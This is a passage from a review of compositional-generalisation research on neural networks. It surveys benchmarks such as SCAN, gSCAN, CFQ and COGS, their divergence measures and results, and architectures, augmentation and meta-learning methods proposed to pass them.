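Some of the middling scores are less impressive than they look. In the "small" split, the grid always contains exactly two circles of the target's colour. When the command named the colour, the network scored 53%, about what it would get by picking one of the two at random. The 55% for yellow squares has a standard deviation of 39 points over three runs, so the average does not describe a typical network. The network scored zero on south-west targets but had some partial success. It attended to the correct cell and stopped in the right row or column in 63% of cases, but it could not combine walking west with walking south.

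Ruis and colleagues also tried a method of generating extra training examples that had worked well on SCAN. It raised the red-square score to 78.8% but did not raise the score on any of the other six splits where they tried it. They concluded that recent successes on SCAN came largely from exploiting peculiarities of that dataset.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) noticed in *ReaSCAN* that the words of a gSCAN command can come in any order without changing its meaning. "Cautiously square red the to walk" could only mean one thing, so a network that ignored grammar could in principle succeed. In the yellow-square split, only 62.7% of the test examples require both the colour and the shape to identify the target. In most of the others, one of the two words is enough.

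ReaSCAN, their replacement, adds relative clauses. The agent might have to find an object that is in the same column as a blue cylinder and in the same row as a small red circle. The grid includes decoys that satisfy only one of the two clauses, or that would be the target if two descriptions in the command swapped places. Both networks that Wu and colleagues tested performed substantially worse on ReaSCAN than on gSCAN.

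The baseline's failures were also partly specific to that network. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) used a general-purpose Transformer, which relies on attention instead of a recurrent state. It got strong results on most of the splits and did better than more specialised designs.

### Questions to a database

In SCAN and gSCAN, someone has to choose what to hold out. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how far any split requires new combinations, and then to build the hardest split a dataset allows. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), pairs 239,357 English questions, mostly about films, with queries to the Freebase database. One of the simplest questions is "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name. The correct output is `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`.

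A program generated every question from 443 rules (SCAN needs 38), so Keysers and colleagues know exactly which rules went into each one. They call the rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. A good test should have the same mix of atoms in training and test but a very different mix of compounds. To compare two mixes, let *p*ₖ be the share of item *k* in training and *q*ₖ its share in the test set. Their similarity is

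*C*(α) = Σₖ *p*ₖ^α × *q*ₖ^(1−α),

which is 1 for identical mixes and 0 for mixes with nothing in common. The two measures are

- atom divergence = 1 − *C*(0.5), over the atoms
- compound divergence = 1 − *C*(0.1), over the compounds.

Setting α = 0.5 gives training and test equal weight, while with α = 0.1 the measure depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, and little on its exact share there.

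For example, suppose a toy split has ten training questions and ten test questions, and the names filling X and Y are equally common in both sets, so we can ignore them.

| Question | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "Who directed X?" | 5 | 0 |
| "Did Y produce X?" | 4 | 0 |
| "Who produced X?" | 1 | 5 |
| "Did Y direct X?" | 0 | 5 |

The four atoms are the "who" pattern, the "did" pattern, "direct" and "produce". Each question uses two atoms, so each set has 20 uses. The atoms' shares of these uses are 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25 in the training set, and 0.25 each in the test set. So *C*(0.5) = √(0.30 × 0.25) + √(0.20 × 0.25) + 0.25 + 0.25 ≈ 0.9975, and the atom divergence is about 0.0025.

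The compounds are the four kinds of question. Only "Who produced X?" occurs in both sets, with a share of 0.1 in training and 0.5 in the test set, so *C*(0.1) = 0.1^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.794 × 0.536 ≈ 0.43. The compound divergence is about 0.57. Without that single training question it would be 1. (The real calculation also covers larger combinations of rules, with weights that prevent double counting.)

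Keysers and colleagues searched for splits that maximised compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The three resulting CFQ splits have compound divergences of about 0.7. No single held-out phrase defines them, and random samples of their training and test questions look much alike. The average scores over five runs are given below, including those for the Universal Transformer, a Transformer variant that applies the same layer repeatedly.

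| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The networks each had about 96,000 training questions for CFQ, so a simple shortage of examples is not an obvious explanation for their errors. Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy on CFQ, while differences in length accounted for only 11% to 22%. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. For example, when asked which female Spanish film producer was someone's spouse, the best network wrote a query that omitted "female". Such a query runs normally but may return a wrong answer.

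A divergence score doesn't identify the kind of combination a network cannot handle. Kim and Linzen (2020) make this criticism in *COGS*, noting that a CFQ split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. Moisio and colleagues dispute that divergence explains difficulty at all, based on experiments with more varied training data.

### Sentences and logical forms

Kim and Linzen went back to hand-chosen gaps, but in something much closer to English. A network trained on COGS must turn a sentence into a formula for its meaning. "A hedgehog ate the cake", for example, becomes

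`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are the positions of the words, counted from zero, and the star stands for "the". The formula describes an event, x2, in which the hedgehog eats the cake.

The training set has 24,155 examples, and the test covers 21 kinds of gap with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen of these kinds require lexical generalisation, which means using a known word in a new position. The other three require structural generalisation, which means using a known type of phrase in a new position or nested more deeply. Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two kinds of LSTM, five times each. The table gives some of their results.

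| Training example | Test example | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexical* | | | |
| "The crocodile blessed William." | "A muffin was blessed." | 99% | 48% |
| "Henry liked a cockroach." | "The cockroach ate the bat." | 87% | 51% |
| "A hedgehog ate the cake." | "The baby liked the hedgehog." | 31% | 18% |
| "shark" (alone) | "A chief heard the shark." | 6% | 1% |
| *Structural* | | | |
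| "Noah ate the cake on the plate." | "The cake on the table burned." | 0% | 0% |
| clauses nested up to twice | clauses nested 3 to 12 times | 0% | 0% |
| phrases like "in the bottle" nested up to twice | the same, nested 3 to 12 times | 0% | 2% |

The networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary new sentences. On the gaps, the Transformer averaged 35%, the LSTM in the table 32%, and an LSTM that reads in both directions 16%. "Shark" is the closest counterpart to SCAN's "jump", and the networks did almost as badly with it. They had some success with "hedgehog", which appeared in a single training sentence.

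When Kim and Linzen supplied 100 training examples for each lexical gap instead of one, the Transformer's average score rose from 35% to 63%. The improvement came only from lexical cases, and its structural scores stayed at zero. A Transformer with nearly five times as many parameters did no better than the original.

Lexical cases make up 18 of the 21 in COGS, so a network that solved all of them would score 86% overall even if it failed every structural case. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as filling fixed templates. SLOG (2023), a successor to COGS, was meant to correct the imbalance between lexical and structural cases. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) lists SLOG's 17 structural cases as six of nesting depth, four of modifiers in new positions, one involving the role of a noun within a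 relative clause, and six of questions with words like "who" and "what".

The zero scores also need careful interpretation. Nesting makes answers longer, and in 90% of the errors on nested sentences the networks stopped too soon, as the SCAN networks had on the length split. Children do hear a few modified subjects, such as "the cake on the table". Kim and Linzen found 13 in a sample of speech to children, compared with more than 100 modified objects. Nobody had tested whether people could handle modified subjects without having heard any.

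The notation may also be part of the difficulty. *ReCOGS* (2023) traces much of the failure to incidental details of the formulas. Since modified phrases never come first in a training sentence, the network never sees a low-numbered variable such as x1 attached to a phrase like "on the table". Moisio and colleagues, who review this work, report that inserting fillers such as "um" and moving phrases to the front of sentences raised accuracy on modified subjects from 0% to 20.5%. The notation was evidently responsible for some of the failure, but most of it remained.

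### Whether the tests agree

If all these tests measured the same ability, a network that beat another on one test should usually beat it on the rest. Sun, Williams and Hupkes checked this in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), using six kinds of network and 18 splits of four datasets. The datasets were SCAN, COGS and two collections of database questions written by people, GeoQuery and Spider. They did not include CFQ or gSCAN, though several of the splits used the CFQ method of maximising divergence. The researchers trained four of the networks from scratch: two LSTMs, a Transformer and a network designed for compositional tasks. The other two, T5 and BART, had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

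For each pair of splits, Sun and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ, which measures how similar two rankings are. Six networks form 15 pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that both splits put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by 15. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average across all pairs of splits was 0.22. Ignoring ties, two splits therefore put a pair of networks in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the networks were retrained from different random starts, rankings on the same split had an average τ of 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits exceeded 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high agreement.

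Two examples show how large the reversals can be. On SCAN's length split, an LSTM scored 15.3% and the Transformer 0.0%, but on the COGS gaps the Transformer led by 56.1% to 21.3%. T5 got 95.0% on the add-jump split and BART 0.4%, yet on COGS they were close, at 82.9% and 78.6%. (Both COGS scores are below the 86% that a network could reach without solving any structural case.)

Length splits of different datasets hardly agreed with each other. Their average agreement was 0.16, and SCAN's length split had a τ of 0.01 with that of COGS. Over all the splits, agreement was slightly higher between those that shared a dataset (0.38) than between those that shared a method of splitting (0.32). Datasets written by people agreed better with each other (0.54) than artificial ones did (0.22).

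Vocabulary also affected the scores. When Sun and colleagues replaced words in some of the datasets with meaningless strings, the scores of T5 and BART dropped sharply, while those of the networks trained from scratch did not. Some of the pretrained networks' apparent ability to compose seems to have come from familiarity with the words. That cannot be the only factor, since BART was also pretrained on English and still failed the add-jump split.

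With only six networks, some of the disagreement must be noise. On the add-jump split, five of the six scored below 1%, so their order means very little. Sun and colleagues checked whether very hard or very easy splits caused the low agreement, and found almost no relation between average score and agreement (a correlation of 0.026). Many of the highest agreements were between a compositional split and an ordinary random one. GeoQuery's random split, for instance, had a τ of 0.84 with one of Spider's compositional splits. So where the tests agree, they may be measuring how good a network is in general.

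Low agreement could mean that there are several compositional abilities, or that there is one and most of these tests measure it badly. Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with both. In either case, T5's 95.0% on the add-jump split measures how well it places one known verb in familiar SCAN constructions. Someone who took that score as a measure of "compositional ability" would have wrongly expected T5 to do well on SCAN's own length split, where it scored 14.1%.

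## Networks and training methods built to pass, 2019–2025

T5 was trained on a large amount of English text before it passed the add-jump split. From 2019 onwards, researchers tried to reach similar scores with networks trained only on SCAN, and within about two years they had several methods that could handle "jump twice". The length split took longer to solve, and almost every network without an explicit mechanism for storing and joining phrases scored about 20% or less on it.

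Each method builds in some knowledge that the original networks had to learn, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the designers supplied. *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports scores for many of these methods alongside those for its own. The figures below for convolutional and equivariant networks come from that paper.

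### Giving "jump" the same role as "walk"

An ordinary network turns each word into one list of numbers, which has to carry both the word's own meaning and its effect on the rest of the command. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, gave each word two lists. The first feeds an LSTM that only chooses which word to look at for each action in the answer. The second is used to convert the chosen word into an action. For "jump twice", the LSTM picks word 1 twice and then stops, and the second list turns "jump" into JUMP both times. The network can learn which words to pick from "walk twice", and how to convert "jump" from the command "jump" on its own.

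This works only if "jump" looks like "walk" in the first channel, and having two channels doesn't ensure that. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore added random noise to the numbers in both channels during training and penalised large ones. Small numbers in heavy noise carry little information, so the network tends to keep only the distinctions needed for the training commands, and the verb's identity isn't needed to determine where to look. The team also stopped feeding the decoder its own previous action, because that would have reintroduced information about the verb.

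The network scored 98.8% on the add-jump split and 99.7% on turn-left. On "around right" it averaged 83.2%, with a standard deviation of 13 points over five runs. The noise and the penalty turned out to matter at least as much as the two channels. With one list per word, the add-jump score fell to 63.4%, but with two lists and neither noise nor penalty it fell to 14.1%. (Both averages hide enormous variation between runs.)

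Yuanpeng Li, the lead author, later gave a mathematical account of why this works. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proves that a network is guaranteed to generalise compositionally if and only if it meets two conditions. Its steps of computation must match the structure of the task, and each intermediate result must preserve exactly the distinctions that the task requires, with none missing and none to spare. The noise serves the second condition. If the numbers in a list have average squared size *P* and the noise has variance α, each number can carry at most

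½ log₂(1 + *P*/α)

bits. The penalty pushes *P* down, and the capacity shrinks until only the necessary information gets through.

For the add-jump split, Li shows that when both channels carry as little information as the training data allow, all four verbs must look identical in the first channel. Part of the proof is a computer search. One program confirmed that the channel can tell all of SCAN's sentence patterns apart with only four groups of words:

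- "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left", "right" and "around"
- "turn", "twice" and "opposite"
- "and" and "thrice"
- "after".

A second program searched for a coding that separated the verbs, fitted the training data and carried no more information than this one, but found none. Linguists would not group "around" with "jump", as this coding does, so a network could pass the split with internal categories very different from those of a grammar.

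The proof also shows how the method avoids the objection that the add-jump split is unfair. By Geiger and colleagues' standard, "jump twice" is unfair because the function for "twice" never received JUMP in training. In the two-channel network, the part that handles "twice" receives a code shared by "jump" and "walk" instead of JUMP, and it has received that code thousands of times. But the proof assumes, among other simplifications, that the network always attends to exactly one word and that training reaches the minimum. The "only if" half of the general theorem also assumes that a guarantee is impossible for inputs that a component has never received. A network that breaks the conditions may still answer correctly, but without a guarantee.

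Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, wired the similarity of the verbs into the network from the start. Let *T* replace every verb in a command with the next one in a fixed cycle, say walk → look → run → jump → walk, and let *T*′ do the same to the actions. A network Φ is equivariant if

Φ(*T*(*x*)) = *T*′(Φ(*x*))

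for every command *x*. "Jump twice" is "run twice" moved one step along the cycle, so an equivariant network that answers RUN RUN to one has to answer JUMP JUMP to the other.

In SCAN, this equivariance is enough to solve the whole add-jump split. A command contains at most two of these verbs, and each becomes "jump" at only one of the cycle's four positions. At least two of the four versions of any command therefore contain no "jump" and belong to the training data. An equivariant network that had learned every training command perfectly would therefore get every test command right. Gordon and colleagues' network scored 99.1%, but its designers had to specify which words are interchangeable, which is the information that the add-jump split withholds. They also had to pair the verbs with the right actions, since the cycles of verbs and actions must run in the same order.

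Swapping all the verbs in a known command together yields only a fixed number of new commands. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) presents a design that can reach exponentially many as the number of verbs in the command grows. SCAN's commands are too short for this to make much difference, but it would in a language with ten verbs to a sentence.

Dessì and Baroni (2019) made the simplest change of architecture in *CNNs Found to Jump Around More Skillfully than RNNs*, replacing the recurrent network with a convolutional one. A convolutional network computes a word's representation from a small window of neighbouring words and passes no state along the sentence. It combines "jump" with "twice" through the same window that it uses for "walk" and "twice". This design favours local combinations but builds in nothing about verbs, so the rise in the add-jump score to 69.2%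 is surprising. The network scored 0.0% on the length split.

### Supplying the missing combinations

In *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, Andreas (2019) changed the training data and not the network. Under the method's rule, if two fragments ever occur in the same context, each can replace the other wherever it occurs. A fragment can include parts of both the command and the answer. In the add-jump training set, "walk" with WALK and "jump" with JUMP both occur as complete examples, so they share an empty context. A program can therefore take "walk twice" with WALK WALK and replace the "walk" fragment with the "jump" one, which gives "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP.

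The program added 395 examples to a training set of 12,620, and an LSTM's score on the add-jump split rose from 0% to 87%. On "around right" it rose from 0% to 82%. Only about 5% of the add-jump test commands were among the generated examples, so the network still had to generalise to the rest. The add-jump result is less remarkable given that Bastings and colleagues' network had already reached 88% with just eight longer "jump" commands in its training data.

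Andreas points out that the method relies on very little evidence. Only three training examples, the one-word commands "run", "walk" and "look", show that "jump" can go where other verbs go. Without them, an ordinary network would learn the remaining data just as well, but the program would generate no examples containing "jump" and the score would drop to zero. Andreas also admits that the rule is false as a general claim about language. Applied to English, it would make many nouns and verbs interchangeable, because words such as "record" can be either.

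*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) objects that augmentation puts "jump" into longer training commands, so a network that then passes the test hasn't shown that it can generalise compositionally. This seems right about the network. But the augmentation program and the network together still start from the original training set and pass without seeing the test data, and a user might not care which one did the composing. The program could do it only because a person had written the substitution rule.

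Later work tried to learn more of the procedure from data. *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization* (2020) replaces the fixed rule with a trained generator. The generator makes mistakes, such as pairing "walk twice after jump twice" with JUMP JUMP JUMP WALK, but the network trained on its output still got that command right. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (Katrapati and Shrivastava, 2025) extracts templates with open slots from the training commands. "Jump twice" becomes a slot followed by "twice". The network outputs an answer containing slot markers, and a small dictionary taken from the one-word commands turns the markers into actions. This method scored 47.8% on the add-jump split and about 20% on "around right". Some errors came from templates that treated "turn around right" and "walk around right" alike, although their answers have different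 forms.

### Why most methods stopped at 20% on the length split

None of this helps much with longer answers. Chen and colleagues tackled this problem by giving their network a small symbolic machine to operate. The machine has a stack, which is a store where the last item in is the first out, and seven instructions for reading words, translating them, and copying and joining the results. For "jump twice", the network reads "jump", translates it to JUMP, reads "twice" and issues an instruction that joins two copies of the stored result. The instruction is the same whether that result contains one action or eight.

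During training, the network searches for a sequence of instructions that produces the correct answer, without being shown the right one, starting with the shortest examples. It also puts two words in the same category if swapping them leaves the sequence of instructions unchanged. "Walk" and "jump" end up in one category, and "twice" and "thrice" in another. The full system scored 100% on the add-jump, "around right" and length splits in all five runs.

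Without the categories, two runs still reached 100% on the length split, but the other three got only about 20%. Chen and colleagues traced the failures to phrases that this split leaves out of training, such as "jump around right thrice", whose correct answer has 24 actions. A network that hasn't learned to treat "thrice" like "twice" can fit the training data perfectly and still attach "thrice" to "right". It then makes three turns and a jump, and does this four times, producing 16 actions.

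This probably explains why so many networks scored about the same. A network that had mastered everything in SCAN except such phrases would score about 20%. The two-channel network scored 20.3%, and the equivariant network scored 15.9%. Swapping verbs can't help, because "jump around left thrice" just becomes "walk around left thrice", which is also missing from training. Data augmentation hasn't solved the length split either, as *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes.

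Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil Is in the Detail*, kept the standard Transformer and changed its settings. They encoded the distance between two words instead of each word's absolute position, and trained the networks well past the point where accuracy on ordinary validation data stops improving. Accuracy on the usual length split was 20.0%, but it rose to 100% when they moved the boundary between training and test from 22 actions to 26. The new boundary puts "jump around left thrice", which takes 24 actions, in the training set. So the network could produce outputs much longer than any in its training data, provided the phrases in them had appeared there. These settings don't help with "jump twice", because they give the network no information about which words are alike. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization*,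 report that a Transformer with similar changes scored 0.0% on the add-jump split.

Two other systems that use explicit rules solved both the add-jump and length splits. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) trains a network to generate a grammar from 100 examples in the training set. The system then tests candidate grammars until one fits the examples. Without that search, it scored 3.5% on add-jump and 0.0% on length. Li, Zhu and colleagues built a system that parses the command into a tree and learns a short program for each word.

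| Method | What its designers supplied | Add-jump | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer LSTM of 2017 | nothing specific to the task | 0.08% | 13.8% |
| Convolutional network | a preference for combining neighbouring words | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Recombined training data | fragments that share a context are interchangeable | 87% | not reported |
| Slot templates | words can fill slots, and one-word commands give their meanings | 47.8% | not reported |
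| Two channels | a word's meaning is separate from its effect on order | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Equivariant network | a list of interchangeable verbs and their actions | 99.1% | 15.9% |
| Transformer with relative positions | distance matters more than absolute position | not reported | 20.0% |
| Stack machine | operations for storing, copying and joining; short examples first | 100% | 100% |
| Grammar-writing network | practice on grammars similar to SCAN's | 100% | 100% |
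| Parser with word programs | commands are trees, and each word is a small program | 100% | 100% |

### The same methods on other tasks

A method designed around SCAN may have captured something about composition in general or only about SCAN. The stack machine is a clear example of a method that captured only SCAN. Li, Zhu and colleagues adapted its code to PCFG, a test in which commands edit strings of letters, and the adapted version scored about zero, even on a random split. Its stack operations could not express functions that take two arguments, and its search for instructions failed with PCFG's larger vocabulary and longer sequences. By contrast, Csordás and colleagues' Transformer, which had failed on SCAN's length split, scored 96% on new combinations of PCFG functions and 85% on longer ones.

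The parser with word programs did transfer to other tasks, scoring 100% on all the PCFG tests and 76.0% on average on handwritten arithmetic, where a Transformer got 53.1%. On arithmetic problems that were both longer and had larger values than those in training, the parser scored 58.2% and the Transformer 19.0%. Li, Zhu and colleagues still expect trouble with real language, because their programs give exactly one output for each input and a sentence often has several good translations.

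Outside SCAN, scoring by exact match can easily mislead, even on the tiny "daxy" translation test. The two-channel network's translations matched the answer key on five of the eight sentences. In the other three, it translated "you are" as "vous êtes" where the key had "tu es", and both are correct French. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore give two scores, 62.5% for exact matches and 100% if either form is accepted.

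How much recombination helps also depends heavily on the dataset. On a split of GeoQuery that holds out whole query patterns, Andreas' method raised accuracy from 39% to 49% when the answers were in the database language SQL. On SCHOLAR, a dataset of similar size, the score was 3% with or without the method. SCHOLAR's queries rarely reuse parts of other queries, so there was little to recombine.

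In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020), Furrer, van Zee and colleagues took architectures proposed for SCAN or for learning algorithms and trained them on CFQ, the database-question test with deliberately difficult splits. The specialised architectures did not improve results significantly, but pretraining a network to fill in missing words in large amounts of ordinary text did. Pretrained networks also rivalled the specialised ones on the SCAN splits that isolate a single primitive.

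This makes sense if most of the SCAN methods solve the same problem, getting a network to treat a new word like a familiar one. Pretraining on English solves that problem as a side effect, since the training text contains "jump" and "walk" in thousands of similar sentences. CFQ's difficult splits recombine whole question patterns, so knowing which words are interchangeable helps only a little. The same is true of the length split, which T5 failed despite its pretraining.

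Under Li's theorem, guaranteeing compositional generalisation requires a network whose structure matches that of the task, so somebody has to know the structure or find a way to learn it. SCAN's designers wrote its structure down in a page of rules, but nobody can do that for most things people want from a language system. Li calls structural knowledge the central bottleneck.

### People and invented words

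In *Human Few-Shot Learning of Compositional Instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) tested people, which the early SCAN papers had not done. The instructions used invented words so that participants could not rely on their English. Participants studied 14 instructions, each paired with a row of coloured circles, and then had to produce the circles for ten new ones. Four of the words stood for single colours, and the other three were functions, such as "fep", which repeated the preceding colour three times. The colour word "zup" appeared only by itself during study, as "jump" does in the add-jump split, and the test then used it in longer instructions.

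The human participants gave exactly the right answer 84.3% of the time, and 82.8% of the time on the eight instructions that tested "zup". An ordinary sequence-to-sequence network trained on the same 14 examples scored 2.5%. So people do generalise from very few examples, roughly as assumed in the SCAN papers, though imperfectly.

Specialised networks later did well on this task. The stack machine scored 100%. The two-channel network got 95.0% on the "zup" items, which Li, Zhao and colleagues describe as the first time that machines had beaten people at learning from a few examples. That reading is generous, because their network got 76.0% on all ten items, below the human score, and its designers had built in a division between meaning and order with such tasks in mind. The participants had no such help from the experimenters, although they had a lifetime of using language.

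Some participants mistakenly treated every word as a colour, including the function word "fep", and gave one circle per word. Others kept the circles in word order when a function required a different order. Lake, Linzen and Baroni took these patterns of error as signs of expectations that people bring to a new language. Such expectations might help a learner when the data fit several rules, as the add-jump data do.

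### Meta-learning

A network can also acquire those expectations through practice instead of having them built in. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning from examples. Lake (2019) applied this to SCAN in *Compositional Generalization through Meta Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. Each problem, or episode, reassigns the four verbs to the four actions. In one episode, "jump" might mean WALK and "run" might mean LOOK. The network receives some example commands with their answers and must carry out new commands under the same assignment.

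There are 24 possible assignments, so memorising one meaning for "jump" doesn't help. The network has to look up what "jump" means in the current examples and apply "twice" to that meaning. At test time, it receives examples from the ordinary add-jump training set, including "jump" paired with JUMP, and has to answer "jump twice". Chen and colleagues list its score as 99.95% on the add-jump split and 98.71% on "around right", but only 16.64% on the length split.

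The obvious objection is that this network has already seen "jump twice" many times, though with a different meaning. Chen and colleagues class the method with those that receive additional training data, drawn from a family of grammars close to SCAN's own. The practice episodes repeatedly show the network that "jump" behaves like the other verbs, which is the fact the add-jump split withholds.

Lake and Baroni extended the approach in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Each episode now had a newly generated grammar in the style of the invented-word experiment, with some words standing for colours and others for functions. A standard Transformer received the study examples and a new instruction together, and had to give the answer. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so it could learn a new grammar only from the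 study examples.

On a grammar that was new to both, people and the network each gave the rule-based answer about 80% of the time. The network also made the same kinds of errors as people, such as giving one circle per word, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such errors in some of the training answers. The match therefore doesn't show that these errors arise naturally from learning to compose, only that an ordinary network can reproduce the human pattern, including its flaws, when trained on data with that pattern.

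Lake and Baroni also trained versions of the network on episodes made from SCAN and COGS. These were almost perfect on the add-jump split and on COGS's lexical cases, where a known word appears in a new position. They failed almost completely on the length split and on the three structural cases in COGS. A standard Transformer trained this way could therefore handle new words as the specialised architectures had, but it had the same difficulty with longer answers and new structures.

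Critics of meta-learning have focused on what the training examples supply. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) observes that the 2023 network in effect encodes the interchangeability of verbs, as Gordon and colleagues' design does. The network learns this from extra training examples in which the commands have different meanings from those in the original grammar. On this view, meta-learning moves the designer's knowledge from the architecture to the choice of episodes, since someone still has to decide that verbs should change meaning between episodes while "twice" keeps the same meaning.

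In their *Nature* paper, Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their network does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it has not practised, and cited its failures on COGS as an example. They argued that people practise too, since children constantly meet familiar words in new combinations and may become more systematic because of it. That is plausible, and it considerably weakens the charge that practice is cheating. But if a learner composes well only where it has practised, its success on the add-jump split gives no assurance that it can handle other kinds of combination.

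## How far training data explains success and failure, 2021–2026

Meta-learning gives a network practice by changing what "jump" means from one episode to the next. Ordinary training data could provide similar practice if they contained more verbs. A network trained on a hundred verbs that combine with "twice" in the same way has much stronger evidence that "jump" does too than a network trained on three. Arkil Patel and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* and concluded that earlier tests had underestimated ordinary networks.

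### More verbs, with "jump" still alone

Patel and colleagues added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" to SCAN, each with its own action and the same grammar as "walk". "Jump" still appeared in training only once, as a one-word command, and the 7,706 test commands stayed the same. The researchers discarded original commands to make room for the new ones, so the training set never exceeded its usual size of about 13,200 commands, and more data can't explain any improvement.

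Ordinary networks score close to zero with only the original three verbs. As the number of verbs grew, both an LSTM and a Transformer improved to nearly perfect scores. The Transformer did about as well as the two-channel and equivariant networks. In another test, with 100 ordinary verbs and ten isolated ones, the best Transformer got 94.5% of 77,060 commands right.

Unlike Andreas' recombination method, adding other verbs never puts "jump" into a longer training command, so the network has to work out how to use it in one. Patel and colleagues also tried replacing the one-word command "jump" with a single longer example, such as "jump thrice and look". Networks trained with 100 other verbs still scored almost perfectly, while networks trained with the original three scored close to zero. This test is very similar to the one Evans proposed for speakers.

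With more verbs in training, the list of numbers that represented "jump" inside the networks also moved closer to those for the other verbs, whereas in Lake and Baroni's network "jump" had almost no close neighbours. This may be why the networks began to treat the words alike, although Patel and colleagues did not establish what caused the shift.

Another experiment suggests that much of the original difficulty was in producing the action JUMP. Patel and colleagues changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK and added no verbs. A Transformer then got nearly everything right, although it had still seen "jump" only once. Lake and Baroni had explained the easier turn-left split in the same way.

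### When more verbs do not help

The more verbs there were, the fewer examples the networks needed. A Transformer could do well with only 2,000, about 15% of the usual number. But the examples had to be spread over the verbs. Networks did poorly when trained on a set in which a tenth of the verbs had 500 longer commands each, three tenths had ten each, and the rest had one each. They did adequately with milder inequality, such as one command for the first verb, four for the second and nine for the third. A verb apparently helps only if it appears in several combinations in the training data.

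Patel and colleagues tested networks of various sizes, all of which could solve the random split, and found that performance on "jump" fell as size increased. They suggest that a larger network can simply memorise such a small dataset. Adding verbs made the drop smaller, presumably because it left more to memorise.

They also checked whether a network could keep what it had learned from varied data. They trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, and then on the original SCAN training set. When they updated all the weights in this second stage, the network did very badly on "jump". When they updated only the word representations and the output layer, it was nearly perfect. So the network had learned rules in the first stage that worked for a new verb, and further training on narrower data made it stop using them, even though nothing in those data contradicted the rules.

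COGS provides a test in language closer to English. Its isolated words have far more counterparts than "jump" has in SCAN, with 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 proper nouns appearing in ordinary sentences. When Patel and colleagues removed increasing shares of these words while keeping the training set at 2,500 examples, accuracy on the isolated words fell.

These experiments undermine the conclusion that ordinary networks can't learn a rule and apply it to a new word. The networks still don't learn as quickly as people, who handled "zup" fairly well after seeing only three other colour words. Patel and colleagues accept that the networks have a weaker tendency to generalise than the specialised designs.

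### Which combinations training has to include

SCAN's verbs are unusually alike, so success with them might not carry over to parts that have less in common. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied a more general family of tasks. They began with a collection of *M* modules, each of which is a grid of numbers. A task selects up to *K* of them, multiplies each by a weight between 0.5 and 1, and adds them together. The total supplies the connections of a small network, which turns an input **x** into the output

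*f*(**x**) = Ω · ReLU((*z*₁Θ₁ + *z*₂Θ₂ + … + *z*ₘΘₘ)**x**).

Here Θ₁ to Θₘ are the modules and *z*₁ to *z*ₘ their weights, which are zero for unused modules. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is an output layer that all the tasks share.

A second network, the learner, receives **x** and a description of the task and must produce the same output. The learner was a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers with no recurrence or attention. There are 560 ways to choose three of the sixteen modules, before counting different weights, and the number grows exponentially as tasks combine more modules. Redhardt and colleagues trained the learner on some tasks and tested it on the rest.

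Performance on unseen tasks improved with the number of training tasks. As the total number of tasks grew, the learner needed more training tasks to perform well, but a smaller share of the total. How the task was described made little difference. In one comparison of six kinds of description, including a verbal instruction and a set of worked examples, the learner accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs with each kind.

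Larger models did better in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, the opposite of what Patel and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Redhardt and colleagues drew fresh inputs throughout training, while Patel and colleagues made 150 passes over a small fixed set, which a model can do well on by memorising. If so, larger size hurts only when the dataset is small enough to memorise.

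Redhardt and colleagues also proved a theorem about network size. The number of units needed to memorise every task grows exponentially with the number of modules, but some multilayer perceptron can always approximate the whole task family to a chosen accuracy with a number of units that grows only linearly. The theorem establishes that such a network exists, but Redhardt and colleagues leave open whether training will find it.

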